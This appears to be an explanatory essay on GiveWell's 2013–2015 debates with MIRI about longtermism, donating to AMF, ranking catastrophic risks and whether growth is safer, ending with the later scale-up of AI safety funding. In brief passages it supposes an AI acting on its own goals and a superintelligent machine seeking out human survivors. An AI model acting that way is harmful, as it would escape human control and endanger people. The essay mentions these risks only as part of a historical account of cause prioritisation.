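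In January, Yudkowsky imagined a lottery ticket that pays its buyer a dollar but has a one-in-100,000 chance of costing somebody else a million dollars, an average harm of $10 per ticket. He argued that even altruists would buy these tickets if they gave unlikely outcomes too little weight. Karnofsky replied that he treats robust probabilities differently from guesses. That answers the example, because the odds of a lottery are well known, but it does not help with dangers whose odds nobody knows.

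Yudkowsky also thought the method could justify too much. He asked why a donor who may set aside huge numbers should give to a deworming charity and not to the local symphony orchestra. Karnofsky answered that he had far more to go on in comparing those two than in comparing deworming with existential risk. He had been to Africa and looked around, and he had data and expert opinion as well as thought experiments. He accepted that someone with different experiences could use his method and support the orchestra, and said this did not bother him very much.

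### "Small but robustly positive"

Cluster thinking explains why Karnofsky did not feel bound by Bostrom's numbers. He still had to explain why someone who cares a great deal about the far future might give to AMF. In July 2014 he gave four reasons why a donor who sees no reliable way to make an enormous difference should make a "small but robustly positive" one, even if the donor can't trace how it would affect the far future.

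- **Track record.** He thought that people who took solid opportunities to do something good had done more for the future than people who acted on theories about it. The steam engine was one of his examples.
- **Unplanned progress.** Civilisation as a whole seemed to have served the far future better than any individual planner. He concluded that people should look for things they can do unusually well, an idea related to broad market efficiency.
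- **Feedback.** People who try to achieve something tangible find out whether it worked, and they learn and gain influence along the way.
- **Safety.** He expected general human empowerment to reduce the risk of global catastrophe, although Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser worried that economic growth could make advanced AI more dangerous.

The track record comes closest to being evidence, but it is an impression of history rather than a count. Far more people have worked on immediate problems than on the distant future, so they would have more successes even if both groups succeeded equally often. Karnofsky also held this claim less firmly than the July post suggests. In their emails, Muehlhauser asked Karnofsky whether he really thought that well-understood, near-term work had done more for humanity's prospects than speculative long-term efforts. Karnofsky said he did, but called it "simply a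 consideration", which detailed knowledge of a particular project could outweigh. He was much more confident that people who gave because they were confused about probabilities had done little for humanity's prospects.

The claim about unplanned progress is an interpretation of the same history, and Karnofsky introduced it tentatively. He supported the claim about feedback with one real case, GiveWell itself. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had suggested that the greatest benefit of donating to AMF might have been to help GiveWell grow and learn. Karnofsky replied that this would not be a coincidence, because doing something well often has such results. The claim about safety is a theoretical argument he had made elsewhere.

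He did not want everyone who cares about the far future to follow this advice. He wrote that people who were well placed to attempt unlikely projects with very large benefits should do so, and that GiveWell was becoming better placed itself. Besides the four reasons, he supported the top charities partly because he gave weight to the possibility that arguments about the far future are mistaken.

### Saving the money for later

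Robin Hanson objected in the comments that Karnofsky had overlooked saving money for later people to spend, an obviously robust way to help the future. He said it might not be the best strategy, but nobody could complain that it was speculative.

Karnofsky doubted that conditions he wrote today would still lead people to spend the money well in 100 years. He also thought that compound interest made saving look better than it was. At a real return of 2%, $1,000 grows to about $1 million in 350 years, but part of the interest may only compensate people for waiting, without creating a matching amount of good. Direct help also compounds, through its flow-through effects.

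*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) later offered some evidence that long-lived funds can work. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, and by 1990 the two funds had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million. Greaves and MacAskill considered 2% a cautious estimate of the annual chance that such a fund fails. That risk would cancel out growth at Karnofsky's 2% return, so their case depends on investments earning more, as they historically have. What the surviving money pays for also matters, and this was Karnofsky's main worry.

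### The argument over AMF

Yudkowsky's strongest objection, made in the early 2014 emails, was that it was "wildly unreasonable" to think that someone looking for the most lives saved per dollar, using well-studied methods, would happen to find the charity that does most for the far future. This did not depend on MIRI being a good charity. He said it was reasonable to think that the best charity for the far future was another one, even one that had never heard of existential risk. Greaves and MacAskill likewise say it would be a "surprising and suspicious convergence" if the same charity were best by both measures, though they do not rule it out.

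Karnofsky replied with his comparison to the dentist, which he meant for donors who know little about the far future. The comparison is imperfect, because a donor can hand money to someone better informed more easily than a dentist can hand over a week's work. But the donor then has to know whom to trust, and Karnofsky thought this was his real disagreement with MIRI's supporters. To an outsider, he said, MIRI's claims had much in common with a get-rich-quick scheme. They were tremendously exciting, benefited the people making them, and might be hard to refute on the spot.

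Yudkowsky warned Karnofsky against "epistemic despair". In 2009, Yudkowsky had predicted that President Obama's economic stimulus would achieve nothing, because he thought economists' models were wrong. By 2014 he believed that if policymakers had shared his doubts and done nothing, there would have been another Great Depression. Karnofsky answered that he was not recommending inaction. He said that if Yudkowsky had been put in charge of the Federal Reserve in 2009, he should have handed it back to its chairman, Ben Bernanke.

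Yudkowsky accepted that he had been arguing against a version of Karnofsky's view held by some of GiveWell's fans. Muehlhauser conceded that MIRI did badly on the checks a busy outsider would make, such as whether accomplished academics agreed with it. Karnofsky said he expected the best giving opportunity to look more like MIRI than like AMF, but he did not know which of the many unusual projects it was and thought "AMF beats a random guess". Yudkowsky still believed that a donor who kept looking could find something clearly better, and Karnofsky agreed that this was their key disagreement.

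His defence of AMF therefore applies only to donors with little time to investigate, and by 2014 GiveWell had the staff and funders to do so. When Yudkowsky asked in January what would change if GiveWell aimed to make a good long-run future more likely, Karnofsky first said "I don't think much would change". He then decided that, unlike five years earlier, he would concentrate somewhat more on AI and the far future. That decision is slightly hard to reconcile with his suggestion in July that valuing the future overwhelmingly, rather than highly, might not change what a donor should do.

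### Is creating a life like saving one?

The January meeting also covered how creating a life compares with saving one, which GiveWell's staff had left open in 2013. In MIRI's summary, the question is whether bringing N people into existence is worth at least 10% as much as saving N lives. Yudkowsky thought creating a life was worth less, but by a "reasonable multiplier" smaller than ten.

Karnofsky doubted that any fixed multiplier was right. He compared the world to a beautiful painting with some dirt on it, where the dirt stands for present suffering. He would very much like to clean off the dirt. He might also like the painting to be larger, but he suspected that beyond a certain size he would stop caring about more of it. He said that a happy civilisation, however enormous, might be worth only three times as much as a happy civilisation of seven billion people.

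Suppose a project cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million. If the future holds 10²³ lives, each worth a tenth of a life saved, the project does as much good as saving 10¹⁶ people. If the value of the future instead levels off at the equivalent of 21 billion lives saved, the project does as much good as saving 21,000 people. It could still be excellent, but a donor would have to compare its cost with that of bednets.

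Yudkowsky tried to show that Karnofsky already valued adding life even when it relieved no suffering. His example was a common chemical that causes painless, fatal heart attacks, so that removing it would simply let people live longer. Karnofsky was not sure that he would value such extra years without limit, and he generally distrusted thought experiments so far from ordinary life. Yudkowsky himself suspected that he might prefer to spend a galaxy's resources on people who already exist rather than on creating quadrillions of new ones, but only because he thought this could produce at least as much happiness.

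### The case since 2014

Greaves and MacAskill have made the strongest later case for putting the far future first. They defend "strong longtermism", the view that the most important thing about our actions is their effect on the far future. Their benchmark is GiveWell's estimate that bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They ask whether $100 can do more for the far future, using three figures for the expected number of future people.

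| Lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing extreme pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

All three projects beat bednets on the two larger figures. On the smallest, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and no machines are conscious, only AI safety beats them. But the AI estimate has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists, and assume that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes, which they consider cautious. Asteroid detection has the best evidence but does worst of the three. Karnofsky's worry about robustness therefore still applies to their most cautious case.

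Their argument holds up better against doubts about the value of creating lives. An AI catastrophe might leave a large population alive but much worse off, so preventing one could be extremely valuable even to someone who sees no value in creating extra people. They also agree with Karnofsky that neglectedness matters, calling it crucial to their argument. They are not sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

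In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that the far future settles fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. He identifies three features of decision problems, concerning probability and decision theory, that make long-term effects less likely to outweigh everything else, and he thinks these features are common. His argument still allows for a few exceptional projects, of the kind Greaves and MacAskill describe, where the far future decides what is best.

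## Which catastrophic risks did GiveWell take seriously, and what did it do about them?

In May 2013, Karnofsky called global catastrophic risks the most worrying objection to his view that general human empowerment is good for the future. The economic growth that makes people healthier and richer also brings more powerful weapons and higher carbon emissions. He listed the risks he knew of, which gave GiveWell a set of causes to investigate.

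### Seven risks

Karnofsky looked for anything that might halt, reverse or greatly slow the rise in living standards. For most of the risks, he also asked whether further progress would help or hurt.

| Risk | How progress could make it worse | How progress could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Wars, terrorism and accidents involving nuclear weapons, biological weapons or AI | More destructive technology | Better security, less war and terrorism |
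| A natural pandemic | Little effect | Better surveillance and drugs |
| Climate change | Higher emissions | Cleaner energy, more money for cutting emissions |
| Stagnation, if innovation dries up | None | Faster innovation |
| Shortage of a key resource, such as oil or water | Faster consumption | Better extraction, substitutes |
| An asteroid, supervolcano or solar flare | Little effect | Better prediction and protection |
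| An oppressive government ruling much of the world | Better tools for war and surveillance | Stronger defences for everyone else |

He thought it quite unlikely that any of these would kill everybody in the next hundred years or so. A weapon would have to be far more destructive than anything that existed in 2013, and somebody would have to use it. Superpowers would have little reason to, and terrorists had rarely obtained the most powerful weapons. A disease would need an unusual combination of deadliness and contagiousness. Even then, some people would probably survive in government shelters or remote places.

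This reasoning works better for bombs and germs than for AI. Karnofsky had grouped AI with weapons, so he asked who would choose to deploy it. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that acts on its own goals, which nobody would need to deploy as a weapon.

Karnofsky weighed the risks against what he called "global upside possibilities", including the end of poverty, wiser decisions across society, and space colonisation, which would make any single disaster less damaging. He could easily imagine a future at least as good as extinction would be bad. He said he might prefer development to stagnation even if it were equally likely to lead to extinction or to a much brighter future. Pablo Stafforini commented that the post blurred two subjects, because it listed mostly survivable disasters and then weighed the benefits of progress against extinction. Karnofsky replied that he saw no specific extinction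 risk as highly probable, and that even if he did, the possible benefits might outweigh it.

### Does it matter whether anyone survives?

Stafforini's complaint came up again at the January 2014 meeting with MIRI, when Yudkowsky questioned Karnofsky's view that a collapse is about as frightening as extinction. The answer affected what GiveWell should study. Muehlhauser said its early investigations covered catastrophes that "knowably don't matter" if most of the value lies in the far future.

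According to the transcript by Muehlhauser and colleagues, Karnofsky drew one pie chart for bioterrorism and another for climate change, each with a thin slice for extinction and the rest for catastrophes that leave survivors. Yudkowsky accepted the charts. He said that climate change could cause extinction only through something fairly exotic, such as a war fought with biological weapons or a collapse from which civilisation never recovered. He partly agreed that whether a disaster could kill everyone was not the most useful way to sort risks. He cared more about whether the future would depend on present trends or on something unprecedented, such as a self-improving AI.

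Nick Beckstead later joined the research team and gave the fullest defence of working on both kinds of disaster in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015). He assumed that humanity's long-run potential matters more than anything else. Even so, he argued, a funder should try to prevent catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions of people as well as those that kill everyone, because the smaller catastrophes are much more likely and civilisation might never fully recover from one.

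This partly answers Yudkowsky's point that a 90% chance of permanent loss is ninety times as bad as a 1% chance. His ratio compares how bad two events would be if they happened, but a donor also needs to know how likely each one is. Suppose that a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions is 90 times as likely as one that kills everyone, and that civilisation has a one-in-90 chance of never recovering from the smaller pandemic. The two pandemics then threaten the long-run future equally.

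The chance that civilisation would never recover from a catastrophe is hard to estimate. In the figures Beckstead cites, the Black Death killed 17–45% of the world's population, but it struck before the rapid progress of recent centuries began. The 1918 flu and the two world wars each killed about 5% or less. Historians also disagreed. David Christian told him that some form of industrialisation was essentially inevitable, while Joel Mokyr thought it had depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe. Beckstead guessed that a full recovery was much more likely than not, but he compared civilisation to a sapling that has lost 40% of its branches. Its owner has hardly any experience of growing trees, so can't be confident that it will still become a great redwood.

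Beckstead considered AI the most debatable case. Muehlhauser had argued that people in bunkers could survive a nuclear war or a pandemic, but that a superintelligent machine could seek them out.

### Is faster growth safer?

GiveWell's top charities were supposed to help the future by making people healthier and richer, so GiveWell had to consider whether economic growth made the world safer. In its May 2013 post on flow-through effects, GiveWell acknowledged that the world might have been safer with no economic development at all, but said that "a faster rate seems safer than a slower rate from here". Karnofsky gave the full argument that July.

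Natural disasters were the simpler case, because development helps people prepare for an asteroid strike without making one more likely. For man-made dangers, he argued that speeding everything up shortens the time between the arrival of a danger and the arrival of protection against it. Somebody can design a deadly virus sooner, but others can also contain it sooner. He also thought that a large share of the total risk came from dangers nobody had yet imagined, and that wealthier and more capable societies would handle these better. In January he added that moving faster leaves "less time for the bad guys to get lucky", because more people work on protective technology than on dangerous technology.

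The argument assumes that danger builds up with time. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives 20 years before the protection against it, and each of those years carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 18%. If all development happens twice as fast, the gap is ten years and the risk falls to about 10%. But if the danger comes from each risky experiment, and scientists fit the same number of experiments into those ten years, the risk is still about 18%.

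Yudkowsky thought faster development could be worse than that. He said that people do not invest in prevention until something has gone wrong on a large scale, and the research then takes time. If biotechnology advanced slowly, the first home-made virus to escape from a basement would probably do limited damage and cause a public outcry, but with faster progress the first accident would be worse and the next would follow sooner. He thought this applied to catastrophic risks in general. Karnofsky said the argument was interesting and that he would think about it.

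Muehlhauser argued that attack is often easier than defence. For example, it is easier to build a nuclear bomb than a shield against one, and easier to make a synthetic virus than to stop it spreading. Karnofsky replied that this argument was too narrowly focused on technical defences, because a richer and more peaceful world would also handle threats better.

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky worried more specifically that extra money and people would speed up AI capabilities more than AI safety. Many researchers can work in parallel on making AI more capable, but the two men thought that making it safe required more steps that had to be done in order. MIRI's summary describes them as "much, much less sure" that growth was harmful on balance than they were of their main claims about AI.

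Karnofsky had already written in the July 2013 post that slower development could be safer if people had identified a danger before it was technically possible and had a promising plan to avert it, but he knew of no compelling example. At the meeting, he said that MIRI's position made sense for people who believed they had such a plan. He also thought advanced AI was overwhelmingly likely to turn out well, so his disagreement with MIRI about growth was largely a disagreement about AI.

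In a comment on the May 2013 list, Beckstead had proposed making the general question easier by asking whether faster growth helps the world adapt to new technology more quickly, and whether it leaves people better or worse prepared by the time they reach a given level of development. They might be less prepared because the technology arrives sooner. But some writers argue that faster growth makes societies more open, democratic and moral, which would help. The July post covers the first question much more fully than the second.

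The second question also bears on Brian Tomasik's objection that reaching the future sooner helps only if it makes that future better. A world that reaches the same technology 50 years earlier, with the same institutions and precautions, may face the same dangers 50 years earlier. Karnofsky's claim that faster growth improves humanity's odds does address this objection, but he supported it with general reasoning rather than evidence about how prepared fast-growing societies are.

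### Ranking the risks

By June 2014, GiveWell had looked briefly at most of the risks it considered promising, and Berger explained how he would choose among them. He used three criteria:

- **Importance.** A global catastrophe would be devastating by definition. Most natural ones are so unlikely that they kill perhaps hundreds or thousands of people a year on average, so the case for working on them depends heavily on how much future generations count.
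- **Crowdedness.** Governments and insurers have little incentive to prevent disasters that may never happen and would mostly harm people not yet born. Apart from climate change and nuclear security, he knew of no such risk that received $10 million a year from philanthropists.
- **Tractability.** This was the weak point. People have little experience of such disasters and may get only one chance to respond, and a donor would struggle to tell whether a grant had reduced the risk.

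Berger tentatively concluded that importance and lack of crowding outweighed the low tractability.

He ranked man-made risks above natural ones, partly because humans have existed for several hundred thousand years. If they had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, their chance of surviving for 300,000 years would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the natural risk is probably lower than 10% per 10,000 years. Berger acknowledged a known flaw in this argument, which is that only a species that has survived can look back at its record. The argument is also consistent with a fair amount of risk. With a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction per century, humans would have had about a 74% chance of lasting this long.

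Data on particular hazards supported the same conclusion. The US National Research Council put the chance of an asteroid impact big enough to be a possible global catastrophe at one in 700,000 a year, or about one in 7,000 per century. NASA had tracked 93% of the asteroids of that size and found none on course to hit Earth in the next few centuries, which left 7% of the original risk, or about one in 100,000 per century. Volcanic eruptions big enough to cause major crop failures were more worrying, with a chance of up to 1% per century, but nobody could prevent them. Antibiotic resistance was a serious health problem but hardly a threat to civilisation, which had managed without antibiotics until about 1940.

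Berger's three leading candidates were all at least partly man-made. He thought each might have at least a 1% chance of causing extreme harm in the next 50 to 100 years, though he called these risks very difficult to quantify. A 1% chance is about a thousand times the remaining asteroid risk, but it is a judgement, while the asteroid figure comes from counting asteroids.

He gave no funding total for AI. The closest figure is in a short overview from earlier that year, in which GiveWell (2014) estimated MIRI's annual budget at about $1.1 million.

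| Berger's order | What it covers | Existing funding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Biosecurity | Pandemics, bioterrorism, biological weapons and dangerous research | About $5 billion from the US government in 2012, but only one US foundation, at a low level |
| 2. Geoengineering research and governance | Studying deliberate ways to cool the planet, and rules for their use | About $10 million a year worldwide, mostly from governments |
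| 3. Artificial intelligence | Accidents, crime, job losses and powerful autonomous agents | About $1.1 million a year at MIRI |

Biosecurity covered both a current threat, flu pandemics, and a possibly larger one, engineered germs. Berger also thought that a small foundation might influence how the government spent its much larger budget.

GiveWell's interest in geoengineering came from distrust of climate forecasts. Karnofsky said at the January meeting that if he could rely on the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, including the economic ones, GiveWell would probably not be considering climate change, given how much attention it already received. He worried that the effects might be much worse than projected. Berger stressed that GiveWell wanted better information and rules, which might make the use of geoengineering either more or less likely.

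### The disagreement about AI

Berger ranked AI third, and wasn't confident that it belonged even that high. Most academic AI researchers didn't seem to see the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk, and he was inclined to defer to them. But he had not seen credible researchers publish a rigorous case for their lack of concern. He thought GiveWell could usefully fund one, even if it showed that the researchers were right. He expected to spend less on AI than on the other two risks.

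Karnofsky added a note to the post saying that he considered AI more promising than Berger did "to a fairly substantial degree". He thought the stakes justified work on it even if that work was fairly unlikely to make a difference. He wanted well-funded, full-time efforts that involved mainstream computer scientists, and he did not think any existed.

His appeal to high stakes and low probability sounds a little like the arguments he had resisted from MIRI's supporters. But this time he was asking a question GiveWell could investigate, which was whether AI researchers had considered the danger and found good reasons not to act, or had simply not acted. He guessed that they had simply not acted, and he hoped to make AI a priority if that proved right.

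### From research to grants

GiveWell's ambitious goal for 2014 was to have a staff member spending much of their time on each cause it chose, and to be ready to give $5–30 million a year to each. In March 2015, its *Open Philanthropy Project update* announced a more flexible plan. The team would keep a longer list of causes instead of committing to a few in advance, and would look for a "big bet" to make within about six months, either a full-time hire or a grant of at least $5 million.

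GiveWell put biosecurity first, and its highest priority was hiring a specialist for it. Its next priorities were geoengineering, AI, geomagnetic storms, and work that would help with several catastrophes at once, such as making the food supply more secure. Geomagnetic storms, caused by solar activity, could damage power grids. One consultant had warned of a global blackout lasting years, but other estimates were much milder, so GiveWell asked the researcher David Roodman to find out who was right.

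GiveWell paused its AI investigation when it learned that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, was planning a conference on the subject. It sent two people. After the conference, a wide range of experts signed an open letter that convinced GiveWell that the risks were real and that useful research was possible. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to such research. GiveWell now saw AI as more important but possibly less neglected, and was unsure what would be left for it to fund.

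In 2016, Karnofsky explained his change of mind in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and found them fascinating, but he assumed that any subject so important must have qualified experts, and that if they ignored MIRI, they probably had strong objections. He thought he had found one such objection in the difference between an AI that works as a tool, answering questions for people, and one that acts as an agent.

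Karnofsky began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting people who worked on AI. Many of their colleagues were uninterested in the risks, or afraid of looking unserious, and did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing them. He was more surprised by the reaction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which he had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack. The book got a good deal of praise, the computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed with a central part of it, and none of the critics Karnofsky read used his distinction between tools and agents. The conference confirmed that the strong objections he had imagined did not exist. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, so he had learned very little from experts' silence.

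In 2015, the Open Philanthropy Project helped fund the Future of Life Institute's call for research proposals, and Karnofsky came to expect very powerful AI sooner than he had before. By 2016 he considered AI risk an outstanding cause for a philanthropist. According to Open Philanthropy's account, he hoped in future to give less weight to a lack of expert endorsement and to investigate strange but important-sounding ideas sooner.

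After GiveWell and Open Philanthropy split in 2017, GiveWell continued to concentrate on global health and poverty. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Karnofsky, left in April 2024, and Berger now runs the organization under the name Coefficient Giving. In 2014, Berger had ranked AI third and expected to spend relatively little on it. AI now receives far more funding than biosecurity, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

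| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, it committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. In 2014, the groups working on global catastrophic risks in general together had a few million dollars a year.

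Berger wrote in 2014 that machines might outperform people in many or nearly all intellectual fields in the coming decades. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has since found that the length of the tasks they can complete is growing fast. Many of these models work as agents, which Karnofsky once thought unlikely, but the catastrophe that MIRI feared has not happened.
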